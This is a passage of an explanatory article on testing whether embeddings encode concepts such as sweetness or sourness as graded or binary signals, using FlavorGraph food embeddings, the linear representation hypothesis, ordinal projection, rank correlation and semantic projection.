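# Graded or binary: testing how learned embeddings encode a concept

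## What graded and binary encodings are

An embedding is the list of numbers a trained model uses to represent an item, such as a word, an image or a food ingredient. Each item is a point in a space with one dimension per number in the list. Human concepts often have a direction in that space, even when nobody labelled them for the model. For example, in many word embeddings the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly parallel to the step from "man" to "woman".

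A direction can encode a concept in a graded or binary way. In a graded code, the average position of items along the direction rises with each level of the concept, so milk lies beyond rice in sweetness and honey lies beyond milk. In a binary code, items with the property share one average position and items without it share another, so milk sits as far along as honey. A recipe tool could use a graded code to look for something slightly less sweet than honey, but a binary code would only let it leave out sweet things altogether.

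*Epicure* (Radzikowski and Chen, 2026) reports both graded and binary encodings in a single set of embeddings. The embeddings come from FlavorGraph, an existing model trained on more than a million recipes and 1,561 flavour molecules, which represents each ingredient as 300 numbers. After merging duplicates, Radzikowski and Chen had 1,032 ingredients, and they used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate each one for the five basic tastes on a five-point scale from none to very high. For sweet, salty and umami (savoury), the ratings rose with position along an axis for the taste, but for sour and bitter they did not. When Gemini was instead used to label each ingredient as notably sour or not, and notably bitter or not, the ingredients labelled yes were separated from those labelled no. Radzikowski and Chen concluded that the embeddings encode sour and bitter as "binary rather than graded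 signals".

### A toy space with two numbers per ingredient

Six ingredients with invented embeddings of two numbers each are enough to show what such a conclusion is about.

| Ingredient | Sweetness | Embedding | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cod | none | (3, 0) | 1.8 |
| Rice | none | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| Milk | moderate | (2, 4) | 4.4 |
| Carrot | moderate | (5, 2) | 4.6 |
| Sugar | very high | (5, 4) | 6.2 |
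| Honey | very high | (5, 6) | 7.8 |

The centroid of a group is its average embedding. The centroid of cod and rice is (2, 1), and the centroid of sugar and honey is (5, 5). Their difference, (3, 4), has length 5, so dividing it by 5 gives an axis of length one, (0.6, 0.8). An ingredient's projection is its position along this axis, calculated as the dot product of its embedding with the axis. Honey's embedding is (5, 6), so its projection is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8.

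The average projections at the three levels are 2.0, 4.5 and 7.0. They rise in equal steps, so this is a graded code. The axis was built without the milk and the carrot, so moving them does not change it. If milk moves to (4, 6) and the carrot to (6, 4), their projections become 7.2 and 6.8, which average 7.0, the same as for the very sweet ingredients. The code is now binary, even though the unsweet and very sweet ingredients have not moved.

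### Five shapes for one function

Both versions of the toy space fit one equation:

embedding = b + g(level) × a + noise

Here a is the axis and b is a background that all the items share. The function g gives how far along the axis each level of the concept moves an item. In the first version, b is (2, 1), and g is 0 for none, 2.5 for moderate and 5 for very high. "Noise" covers everything else about the item. For the carrot it is (1.5, −1), and in a real embedding it would include the information that a carrot is a hard, cheap vegetable.

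Taking the dot product of both sides with a gives the projection onto the axis, which is a constant plus g(level) plus the part of the noise that lies along the axis. If that noise averages out at each level, the mean projections follow the shape of g. In real data, it may not. Radzikowski and Chen found a cosine of 0.40 between their sweet and sour axes (0 would mean a right angle, 1 the same direction), which they attribute to fruit and to condiments that combine the two tastes. A projection onto the sweet axis may therefore partly reflect sourness.

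Calling sour binary and sweet graded assumes that each taste has an axis. The two kinds of encoding differ in the values g takes between the ends of that axis. A test with only two levels of a concept can't distinguish them, because a straight line and a step both fit any two points. The test needs at least one level in the middle, and more are better.

With five levels, g can take at least five shapes. The invented level means below start from zero at "none".

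| Shape | None | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear gradient | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Uneven gradient | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Binary step | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Curve, along the end-to-end axis | 0 | −0.6 | 2 | 4.6 | 4 |
| Curve, along a second direction | 0 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 0 |
| No encoding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whether a gradient counts as linear or uneven depends partly on the scale of the labels. In Radzikowski and Chen's data on chilli heat, cayenne has 40,000 Scoville units and habanero 250,000, so the gap between them is more than five times the distance from zero to cayenne. On the logarithmic scale they used to plot heat against projection, the same gap is 0.8, while the gap between cayenne and a mild pepper of 400 units is 2. A code with equal steps on the logarithmic scale is therefore very uneven in Scoville units. For ratings like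 "low" and "high", nobody knows the right spacing, so a claim of equal steps is weaker than it seems. For most purposes, it matters more that the means rise at every level.

The step in a binary code can fall between any two adjacent levels. If the model encodes only very sweet things as sweet, the means are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4. There is no sharp border between a step and a steep gradient. Means of 0, 0.1, 2, 3.9 and 4 rise at every level, so they meet the definition of a graded code, but nearly all of the increase happens around "moderate".

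Averages can also hide whether an encoding is graded or binary. If ingredients rated "moderate" have a mean of 2, they may all lie near 2, or half may lie at 0 and half at 4. A binary encoding produces the second pattern when the rater's middle category includes items on both sides of the model's dividing line. Only the spread of the individual items distinguishes the two cases.

The curve does not fit the equation with one axis; it needs two axes, each with its own function. Its five points are evenly spaced along three quarters of a circle, in order from "none" to "very high". But when the points are projected onto the straight line from "none" to "very high", "low" falls before "none" and "high" falls beyond "very high".

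In the last row, the means are flat. The embeddings lack the concept only if the means are flat in every direction. A flat result along one axis is much weaker evidence, because that axis may be a poor choice.

### What "linear" implies about degree

The equation applies only if a concept has a direction. Neural network researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. Under it, networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, the space of the numbers they compute internally. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe it as the idea that a network encodes information as a weighted sum of "feature vectors". Most versions of the hypothesis do not support reading this sum as a graded code, even though the weights can be large or small.

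The definition that made the term popular comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Under this definition, a representation is linear if each feature, roughly a property of the input, has a direction W, and the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value x. For a single concept, W is the axis a and x is g(level). In the paper's experiments, each feature was either absent or had a value drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, so the toy networks' features were graded. The graded values were an assumption about the synthetic data, and a feature that only took the values 0 and 1 would also meet the definition.

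Elhage and colleagues also point out that features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and that only the map from features to activations is linear. So g can take any shape. A step function, for example, is a poor linear representation of how sweet something is but a perfect one of whether it is sweet. They accept that whether a representation is linear therefore depends on what we count as the features.

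In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), co-author Chris Olah wrote that the definition had conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah kept the second claim and split it into two properties. "Composition as addition" means that features are combined by adding their vectors. "Intensity as scaling" means that a stronger instance of a feature is the same vector made longer, so each feature traces a ray whose points represent different intensities, possibly with a shifted zero point.

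Olah's definition bears most directly on degree of all the versions, and it excludes the horseshoe as a code for intensity. If more sweetness turned the embedding to a new direction, that would be a change of meaning under this definition. The step is still allowed, because a feature that a network only switches on at one strength has no intermediate strengths to check, so it satisfies "intensity as scaling" trivially. Equal differences on a human scale also need not match equal differences in intensity. Intensity is a quantity inside the network, and what a rater calls "very high" might have twice the intensity of "high", or ten times. Olah offered all this tentatively, and considered but did not adopt a third condition, that a linear function can recover the intensity up to some noise.

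Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some or many features have directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority do. Smith regards the weak form as well supported and the strong form as speculative. Neither form depends on the shape of g, so both could still be true if bitterness were encoded as a step. If bitterness were encoded along a curve, that would count against the strong form only.

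The most formal treatment is by Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They restrict attention to concepts with two values, which they define through pairs of words that differ in nothing else, such as "king" and "queen". They then separate three senses in which such a concept can be linear:

- In the subspace sense, the differences between the words of all such pairs point the same way.
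- In the measurement sense, a linear function of the representation gives the probability of a concept's value.
- In the intervention sense, adding a vector changes the concept's value and leaves unrelated concepts alone.

None of the three senses implies a graded encoding. The subspace sense fixes the direction of each difference but not its length, so the vector from "king" to "queen" may be much longer than the vector from "man" to "woman". The concept also has only two values, so there is no middle level to encode.

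In the measurement sense, the graded quantity is the probability of a concept's value. A language model of the kind they study gives each possible next word a probability proportional to the exponential of the dot product between a vector for the text and a vector for the word. The logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king" is then the dot product of the text's vector with the difference between the two word vectors. So the projection of a text onto the English-to-French direction tracks how likely the next word is to be French, not how French anything is. Similarly, in the intervention sense, adding more of the vector makes the target value more probable. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the framework to features without a natural opposite, but its example, whether a text is about an animal, is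 also binary.

This result does not apply directly to FlavorGraph, which does not predict words. But I think the same ambiguity affects any projection that rises with a rating.

Ingredients rated "very high" may lie further along the sweet axis because they are sweeter, or because recipes give stronger evidence that they belong in the sweet category.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which changes of coordinates leave them intact. One of these claims is the additive equation, a bias plus a sum of directions with coefficients. Its coefficients, and therefore the shape of g, stay the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, with or without a shift. Projections of individual items can change under the same transformations. For example, multiplying the first number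 of every embedding in the original toy table by ten moves the three level centroids to (20, 1), (35, 3) and (50, 5), still in equal steps on a straight line. But along the new axis cod is at 29.7 and milk at 20.4, so cod now ranks as sweeter. Scores that depend on individual projections, such as rank correlations, can therefore change while the underlying gradient does not.

### A claim about grading needs four things fixed

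In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) count 612 papers that had used the term "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2025, up from 5 three years earlier. Most of this work relies on the weak form of the hypothesis, which holds that some features are represented linearly, and they object that this form is nearly impossible to refute. For instance, language models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle, but a defender can always reply that weekdays were not among the "some" features. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a given model, location in it (such as a layer), feature and dataset.

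How well an embedding seems to encode a concept can depend on how the concept is defined and which test is used. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers told black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but classifiers for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. GloVe, a set of word embeddings, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one.

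Lee and colleagues propose a definition in which a feature has a target value for each item, a measure of error and a tolerance. A model represents the feature linearly if some linear function of the embedding, plus a constant, predicts the target with an average error within the tolerance. They treat whether the model then uses the representation as a separate question.

Whether an encoding counts as graded depends mostly on the target and the tolerance. Predicting the level, numbered 0 to 4, with squared error as the measure tests for a linear gradient, while predicting yes or no tests for two groups. A loose tolerance makes the two hard to distinguish, because a purely binary code can then pass for a fairly good linear representation of degree. For example, if there is no noise and each level has equally many items, the best linear prediction from the step in the table of shapes is 0.5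 for the two lower levels and 3 for the three upper ones, which accounts for 75% of the variance in the level numbers.

On this definition, "sour" in Radzikowski and Chen's study is two features, a five-level rating and a yes-or-no answer, which Gemini supplied in separate passes. A test can succeed on one and fail on the other without contradiction, but combining the two results into a single conclusion about sourness requires further argument. Results also depend on the dataset. For saltiness, the rank correlation between rating and projection was 0.25 across the 6,653 original entries and 0.40 across the 1,032 merged entries, whose embeddings are averages of the originals.

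## Choosing the items and their labels

The saltiness correlation improved because Radzikowski and Chen cleaned up the ingredient list and had Gemini label the new list. They did not change the model or the test.

### What FlavorGraph learned from

In *FlavorGraph*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2021) built a network of 6,653 ingredients and 1,645 chemical compounds. They linked two ingredients if recipes combine them more often than chance would predict, and linked an ingredient to the compounds it contains. Only 416 ingredients are linked to any compound. They then generated about 1.1 million walks through the network and trained the embeddings so that neighbours on a walk had a large dot product.

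The model was given no taste levels, and its flavour compounds don't include sucrose, glucose, fructose or sodium. Radzikowski and Chen therefore conclude that its information about sweetness and saltiness comes from which ingredients appear together in recipes.

### 138 entries for beef

The 6,653 entries include aluminium foil, bleach and bird seed. They also include 138 kinds of beef, from "80% lean ground beef" to "beef tenderloin steak". Every entry counts equally in a centroid or a correlation, so beef has 138 times as much influence as cumin, which has one entry.

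Radzikowski and Chen used Gemini 2.5 Flash to remove brand names, discard non-foods and merge variants. A human curator then reviewed the whole list, typically changing 5–10% of it. Each of the 1,032 remaining ingredients got the average of its original embeddings.

The beef entries have an average cosine of 0.29 with each other, compared with 0.28 for random pairs of ingredients. If n vectors of length one have an average pairwise cosine of c, the squared length of their average is (1 + (n − 1)c)/n. The average of the beef entries has a length of 0.54, so nearly half the length cancels out. The remainder is what the beef entries share, and most of that is probably common to all ingredients. Cumin has only one entry, so averaging doesn't remove any of that entry's quirks.

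Averaging can also create a gradient. Suppose a model encodes sweetness as a step, with plain yoghurt at 0 and sweetened yoghurt at 4. Averaging the two entries gives yoghurt a value of 2. A rater would probably call yoghurt mildly sweet, so the merged data would suggest a graded code that the model doesn't have. It is safer to label the entries first and merge only those with the same label.

Retraining on a clean list avoids averaging. In a May 2026 follow-up, Radzikowski and Chen cleaned the vocabulary down to 1,790 ingredients before training three new models on about 4.1 million recipes. They correlated the projections of held-out ingredients with taste scores from another language model, Claude. Averaged over the five basic tastes, the correlations were 0.32, 0.42 and 0.47 for the three models. In the first study, the average was 0.24 because the correlations for sour and bitter were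 close to zero.

At least one of the two supposedly binary tastes, sour and bitter, probably has some ordered signal in the best new model. If both were still at zero, the other three tastes would have to average 0.78, and none of those got above 0.48 on held-out ingredients in the first study. The recipes, vocabulary and labels all changed at once, so it is hard to say which made the difference. Other researchers can look into it using Kaikaku's *epicure-core*, a public release of one of the new models, but the first study's merged embeddings are proprietary.

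### Ratings, yes-or-no answers and measurements

Labels for a concept like sweetness can be ordered ratings, answers to a yes-or-no question, or measured quantities such as grams of sugar. Only ratings and measurements have middle values, so a test for a graded code needs one of them.

Ratings are easy to get from a language model, but their quality varies. Radzikowski and Chen gave Gemini example foods for every level. For sweetness, the "low" examples were milk, carrot and corn, and the "high" examples were honey, maple syrup and banana. This scale is fairly coarse, since it puts banana at the same level as honey.

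Language models also tend to use only part of a scale. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had several models score political texts from 1 to 9. Llama-3.3-70B gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8 for negativity. Scores based on human comparisons of the same texts had a different distribution, and the models agreed with each other only moderately at best. Labels like these leave almost no items in the middle, so even a perfectly graded code would be hard to recognise. According to *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), direct scoring also systematically avoids the ends of the scale.

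Asking the model to compare items works better than asking it to score each one. The researcher asks which of two ingredients is more sour, repeats this for many pairs, and fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that ingredient i is judged more sour than ingredient j as e^z_i / (e^z_i + e^z_j), where z is an ingredient's place on the scale. The researcher doesn't need to compare every pair. One of the datasets used by Licht and colleagues has 935 texts and 9,489 human comparisons, so each text appears in about 20. At that rate, 1,032 ingredients would need around 10,000 comparisons out of a possible 531,996.

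Licht and colleagues got even better results from direct scores by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If a model gives a probability of 60% to a score of 3 and 40% to a score of 4, the item gets 3.4. This takes one query per item and breaks many of the ties, though it helps less when the model is very confident in one number.

Measurements don't depend on a language model's output, but they describe only chemistry and aren't available for every ingredient. Radzikowski and Chen found entries in FoodData Central, the nutrient database of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), for 712 of the 1,032 ingredients. Most of the missing ingredients were specific to one food culture, like gochujang, or mixtures, like Worcestershire sauce.

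### Inherent taste and typical use

Radzikowski and Chen told Gemini to rate the "inherent taste of the ingredient itself" for sweet, salty, sour and bitter, and to ignore its use in recipes. But for the yes-or-no questions, they told it to classify each ingredient "as it is typically used in cooking". The two sets of labels therefore differ in what they describe as well as in how fine-grained they are.

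This matters for ingredients like cocoa powder, which is very bitter on its own but usually goes into recipes with plenty of sugar. FlavorGraph was trained on recipes, so it is more likely to encode how an ingredient is used than how it tastes on its own. Sour and bitter may have failed the graded test partly because their ratings measured the wrong thing. That can't be the whole explanation, since sweet and salty passed with the same instruction. Gemini also didn't always follow the instruction about cooking. It labeled vanilla as notably bitter, which is true of the extract but not of a cake made with it.

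For texture, both prompts specified typical use, so the labels should match better. Radzikowski and Chen print both kinds of label for 19 ingredients. Counting every rating of "hard" or above as a yes reproduces all the answers about hardness except the one for sugar, which Gemini rated as hard but said was not hard. For moisture, counting only ratings above "slightly moist" as a yes reproduces every answer except the one for lemongrass. Gemini rated lemongrass, almond, butter and parmesan as slightly moist, but of these four it called only lemongrass notably moist. The table has no sour or bitter ratings, so we can't make the same comparison for those two tastes, where it matters most.

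It is better to make the yes-or-no labels by cutting the ordered scale. A five-level scale can be cut in four places, and a researcher should either choose one before looking at the embeddings or report results for all four. The graded and binary tests then use the same judgements about the same items, so a difference between their results can't come from a change in the question asked.

One reason to ask for new yes-or-no answers is that they don't inherit the errors in the ratings, so they are a good check on the labels. If the ingredients with a "yes" for sour mostly have high sour ratings, the labels are consistent. If they are spread across all the rating levels, neither set of labels is reliable enough to test an embedding.

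### Rare top levels and ties at "none"

Ordinal projection draws its axis from the centroid of the "none" items to the centroid of the "very high" items, so if only a few items have one of these labels, those few determine one end of the axis. Suppose the embeddings have length one and a typical item lies 0.85 from the centroid of its level, which is roughly what an average cosine of 0.28 between items at the same level implies. If the top level has five items, their centroid will be about 0.85/√5 = 0.38 from the true one. If the true distance between the two ends is 0.4, the estimated axis will have a cosine of only about 0.73 with the true axis. With 100 items at the top level, the cosine is about 0.98.

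This may have affected sour and bitter. Radzikowski and Chen describe sugar and honey as "very high" in sweetness, but lemon and vinegar only as "high" in sourness, and coffee and dark chocolate only as "high" in bitterness. If these descriptions are exact, the group at the top of the sour axis excludes lemon and vinegar and is probably small. They may not be exact, because Radzikowski and Chen also describe miso as very high in umami, while their table lists it as high. Pooling the top two levels would give a steadier axis but leave one fewer level. The yes-or-no test has the same weakness when few items get a yes.

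Most ingredients aren't sour or bitter at all, so many items tie at "none", which limits how high Spearman's rho can go. If the projections have no ties, the highest possible rho is the square root of 1 − Σf³, where f is the share of items at each level. The table compares a perfect gradient with a perfect step between "none" and everything else. Neither has noise between levels, and items are in random order wherever the encoding doesn't distinguish them.

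| Items included | Rho for a gradient | Rho for a step |
|---|---|---|
| 20% at each of five levels | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 80% at "none", 5% at each other level | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Same, leaving out the "none" items | 0.97 | 0 |

When 80% of items are labelled "none", rho is almost useless for telling a graded code from a binary one, because it mostly measures a yes-or-no distinction, whether the "none" items lie below the rest. Repeating the correlation without those items makes the difference between the codes visible again. Ties also make it unfair to compare the rho of a common taste with that of a rare one, though they can't explain why the rho for sour was about zero.

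In the yes-or-no test, a "yes" group can include every level from "low" to "very high". If the code is graded, these levels are spread out along the axis, which increases the standard deviation within the group and lowers Cohen's d, even though a graded code contains more information about the taste than a binary one.

### Umami and salt

Soy sauce, miso and aged cheese are high in umami and also salty. The cosine between the umami and salty axes is 0.60, so an ingredient can score high on the umami axis just by being salty. Partial correlation is one way to check for this. Radzikowski and Chen used linear regression to remove what an ingredient's projections onto the other four taste axes could predict, then correlated what was left. Rho fell from 0.50 to 0.15 for umami, but only from 0.39 to 0.28 for sweet.

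With a single competing concept, the formula is

partial r = (r_RP − r_RS × r_PS) / √((1 − r_RS²)(1 − r_PS²))

where R is the umami rating, P the umami projection and S the projection onto the salty axis. If r_RP is 0.5, and we suppose that r_RS is 0.6 and r_PS is 0.7, the result is 0.14. A respectable correlation can therefore be almost entirely due to salt.

With 1,032 ingredients, a correlation of 0.15 is still unlikely to be chance, but it is weak evidence for a separate umami gradient. The figure may be too low because savoury and salty go together in food, so removing everything that saltiness predicts also removes some real information about umami. But the salty axis measures saltiness imperfectly, so some of salt's influence may remain and inflate the correlation.

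Choosing better items helps more than any correction. Mushrooms and tomatoes have umami but not much salt, while capers are salty without much umami. If the umami projection still rises with the umami rating among ingredients with the same salt rating, salt does not explain the rise.

The yes-or-no test needs the same check. The sour axis overlaps with the sweet one, so separating sour from non-sour ingredients may partly mean separating fruit from everything else.

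### Checks against laboratory data

Gemini and FlavorGraph may agree because they learned from some of the same recipe websites. To test this, Radzikowski and Chen kept the axes based on Gemini's ratings but correlated the projections with laboratory measurements from the USDA and FooDB, a database of food compounds.

| Axis | Measured quantity | Ingredients | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet | Total sugars (USDA) | 416 | 0.41 |
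| Salty | Sodium (USDA) | 684 | 0.29 |
| Umami | Glutamic acid (FooDB) | 494 | 0.24 |

They also built axes for five nutritional quantities, including protein and fat, from the lowest third of measured values to the highest third. These axes had correlations of 0.44 to 0.47 without using any ratings from a language model. So the embeddings contain information about what is in food, and the sweet axis in particular reflects more than agreement between two models.

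The umami check is less independent than it looks, because glutamic acid is one of the compounds FlavorGraph was trained on. The check's correlation was 0.31 among ingredients with direct links to compounds and 0.19 among the rest.

None of these checks shows that a code is graded. A step can also produce a rank correlation of 0.41 if the ingredients above it contain more sugar than those below. The checks also don't show that the sweet axis represents taste, since it could represent use in desserts, which tend to contain sugar. Sour and bitter, the tastes whose encoding is in dispute, had no laboratory check.

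Measured nutrients only partly predict how foods taste to people. *Taste of Modern Diets* (Teo, Tso and colleagues, 2021) compared nutrient contents with taste intensities rated by a trained panel for 263 foods eaten in Singapore. Sweetness correlated with sugars at 0.72 in unprocessed foods but at 0.42 in ultra-processed ones. Saltiness correlated with sodium at 0.84 in ultra-processed foods. Sweeteners add sweetness without sugar, and the sugar in gingerbread masks the taste of its salt. A correlation of 0.41 between sugars and an embedding is therefore better than it seems, although the two studies used different foods and different kinds of correlation.

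The panel's ratings would make better labels than Gemini's answers or sugar content. They come from a published database of 892 foods and drinks, which gives the intensity of all five basic tastes on a 100-point scale. Many of its entries are whole dishes, so only some would match an ingredient list.

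## Testing for a gradient by ordinal projection

Once every item has a level, a researcher can run an ordinal projection, the test behind the claim that FlavorGraph encodes sweet, salty and umami as gradients. It has five steps:

1. Average the embeddings of the items at the lowest level, and do the same for the highest level.
2. Subtract the low centroid from the high centroid.
3. Divide the difference by its length to get an axis of length one.
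4. Take the dot product of every item's embedding with the axis, including the items at the levels in between.
5. Calculate Spearman's rho between the items' levels and their projections.

The subtraction cancels b, the background that all items share, because both centroids contain it. In Radzikowski and Chen's printed algorithm, every embedding starts with length one, so an ingredient can't get a high projection just because its embedding is long.

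Rho is the Pearson correlation between ranks. Tied items share the average of the ranks they occupy. The table gives the ranks of the six ingredients in the graded and binary versions of the toy space. In the binary version, milk and the carrot lie as far along the concept direction as sugar and honey.

| Ingredient | Sweetness | Rank by level | Rank by projection, graded | Rank by projection, binary |
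|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cod | none | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Rice | none | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Milk | moderate | 3.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Carrot | moderate | 3.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Sugar | very high | 5.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Honey | very high | 5.5 | 6 | 6 |

All three sets of ranks average 3.5. In the graded version, the products of each ingredient's two deviations from 3.5 add up to 16. The squared deviations add up to 16 for the levels and 17.5 for the projections, so rho is 16/√(16 × 17.5) = 0.96. This is the highest value possible with these labels, because the levels have ties and the projections don't.

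Many textbooks give a shorter formula, 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. It is exact only when there are no ties. If 80% of ingredients are at "none" and 5% are at each of the other levels, the short formula gives about 0.26 for random projections. Breaking ties by an item's place in the list is also a mistake, though usually a smaller one. In *Retrieval Geometry Shapes Cache-Based Clip Adaptation* (2026), a study of image embeddings, five of sixteen values tied at zero, and breaking them that way would have raised one rho from 0.756 to 0.771.

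### What a high rho leaves open

Radzikowski and Chen write that the procedure tests whether the embedding space "encodes the ordinal structure of the dimension as a linear gradient". Rho can't show that the gradient is linear, because it only measures whether one quantity rises with another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes in its definition of rho that the rise doesn't have to be linear. The linear and uneven gradients in the table of shapes can therefore have the same rho.

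A binary code can also score well. In the binary version of the toy space, the sum of products falls from 16 to 12, but rho is still 0.72. Even if the moderately sweet foods, milk and the carrot, ranked below cod as the least sweet, rho would be 0.48.

It stays that high because the two ends are in the right order. In the data used to build the axis, the high centroid always projects further along it than the low centroid, by exactly the distance between them. No such order is guaranteed for held-out items or for the middle levels, which aren't used to build the axis. Only the middle levels can distinguish a gradient from a step, but rho combines them with the ends.

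It is possible to work out how high a pure step can score. Suppose a share p of the items lies below the step, and the items' order is random on each side of it. With ranks expressed as fractions of the total, the covariance between the two rankings is p(1 − p)/4. The variance is 1/12 for the projections and (1 − Σf³)/12 for the levels, where f is the share of items at each level. In a large sample, this gives

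rho = 3p(1 − p) / √(1 − Σf³)

If the labels have no ties, a single step gives a maximum rho of 0.75, when it divides the items in half. With five equally common levels and a step between "low" and "moderate", rho is 0.73. A value above 0.75 is evidence against a single step if the labels have few ties and the scored items were not used to build the axis. A lower value could come from a clean step or a noisy gradient.

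### The results for food

Radzikowski and Chen ran the test on eight ordered concepts. These are the results with all the ingredients used both to build the axis and to measure the correlation:

| Concept | Ends of the axis | Ingredients | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chilli heat | mildest and hottest thirds | 57 | 0.76 |
| Climate, by latitude | lowest and highest thirds | 509 | 0.57 |
| Umami | none and very high | 1,032 | 0.50 |
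| Salty | none and very high | 1,032 | 0.40 |
| Sweet | none and very high | 1,032 | 0.39 |
| Processing | unprocessed and ultra-processed | 1,032 | 0.37 |
| Bitter | none and very high | 1,032 | 0.03 |
| Sour | none and very high | 1,032 | −0.02 |

The top six correlations are all significant at p < 0.001, but with 1,032 ingredients a rho of about 0.10 would reach that level. The correlations for bitter and sour are indistinguishable from zero, which several kinds of encoding could produce.

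Chilli heat has the highest score but the weakest evidence. The test covers only spicy ingredients, and about 38 of the 57 were also used to build the axis. On held-out ingredients, the average rho is only 0.20.

The climate result has a different problem, because climate is confounded with cuisine. Gemini assigned ingredients to climate zones, from tropical to subarctic, and Radzikowski and Chen ordered the zones by latitude. Coconut, lemongrass and tamarind lie towards the tropical end of the axis, and rye, barley and dill towards the other. These ingredients also belong to different cuisines, and FlavorGraph learned mostly from recipes. When Radzikowski and Chen averaged the distinctive savoury ingredients of each cuisine, South Asia and Latin America fell clearly on the tropical side (−0.35 and −0.30), while a group covering northern Europe and the United States fell slightly on the other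 side (0.12). Two clusters of cuisines could therefore produce much of the correlation, even if the zones were not ordered within each cluster.

The three tastes that passed scored 0.39 to 0.50, well within the range a step can produce, so these scores don't show that "moderate" lies beyond "low", or "high" beyond "moderate".

### Drawing the axis from antonyms

The ends of an axis don't have to be labelled items. Researchers draw an axis in four main ways, which differ in the labels they need and in whether the middle levels affect the result.

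| Source of the axis | What it requires | Levels that shape the axis |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme items | items known to be at each end | lowest and highest |
| Antonyms | opposite words in the same embedding space | none |
| Regression | levels or measurements for many items | all |
| Antonyms adjusted by ratings | both words and ratings | all |

The antonym method for rating objects is called semantic projection. Grand, Blank and colleagues described it in the 2018 preprint *Semantic Projection*, later published in *Nature Human Behaviour* (2022). They used GloVe embeddings trained on 42 billion words of web text. To get an axis for size, they subtracted each of "small", "little" and "tiny" from each of "large", "big" and "huge", then averaged the nine differences. The result equals the centroid of the "large" words minus the centroid of the "small" words, so the calculation matches ordinal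 projection except that adjectives define the ends instead of labelled items.

Grand and colleagues then projected the names of animals, cities, sports and other things onto axes for features such as size, danger and cost. They tested 52 category-feature pairs, mostly with about 50 items. For each pair, 25 people rated every item on a slider from 0 to 100. They did not use the ratings to build the axes, so the correlations don't have the built-in advantage of ordinal projection.

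The median Pearson correlation was 0.47, and 25 of the 52 pairs exceeded 0.5. At the median, the projection put 65% of item pairs in the same order as the human ratings, compared with 50% for guessing. A correlation of around 0.5, like the one for umami, can therefore leave about a third of item pairs in the wrong order. Some of the mismatch arises because the raters also disagreed with each other. Adjusting for this raised the median correlation to 0.61.

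Correlations ranged from −0.15 for the cost of cities to 0.94 for the gender of first names. The gender result is one of the least informative about grading because Grand and colleagues had picked 20 male names, 20 female names and only 10 unisex ones. If the embeddings encoded gender as a pure step, with half of the unisex names on each side, and people rated the unisex names exactly halfway, the correlation would still be 0.89. Grand and colleagues note that the method works for features that people judge to be nearly binary, such as the wetness of animals, as well as for more continuous ones.

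To check whether a few extreme items, like whales and mice for size, were responsible for the correlations, the researchers removed the ten items with the most extreme ratings for the 31 pairs with significant results. The median correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.50, but agreement between raters fell by a similar amount, from 0.80 to 0.66. So the axes order the less extreme items to some extent, which is better evidence for grading than the overall correlation.

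Both ends of the axis are necessary. When Grand and colleagues projected items onto only the "large" words, or their equivalents for other features, the median correlation was 0.18, and with only the "small" end it was zero. A word's embedding contains a lot that is unrelated to the feature, and subtracting the antonym's embedding cancels much of it. *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (2026) uses the same subtraction to score images of objects in models that embed both text and images.

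The method also works on the internal activations of language models. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, tested 360 words on 32 scales, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, in two Llama models. They built each axis from ten pairs of antonyms and compared the words' projections with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. The correlations ranged from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8, and the 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 70-billion-parameter one. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, had found similarly high correlations in the embeddings that language models assign to words before processing them.

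However, these axes overlap heavily. If the 32 axes were at right angles, any three dimensions could account for only about 9% of their variance. In the smaller Llama model, the top three account for more than 45%. A word's position on the beautiful–ugly axis may therefore partly reflect whether it is good or bad in general, just as position on the umami axis partly reflects salt.

FlavorGraph contains ingredients but no adjectives, so one cannot draw a line in it from "bland" to "sweet". Even in embeddings that contain such adjectives, the choice of words matters. Grand and colleagues found that a single line, such as the one from "tiny" to "huge", had an average cosine of only 0.53 with the average of the other eight lines for the same feature.

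### Fitting the axis to every level

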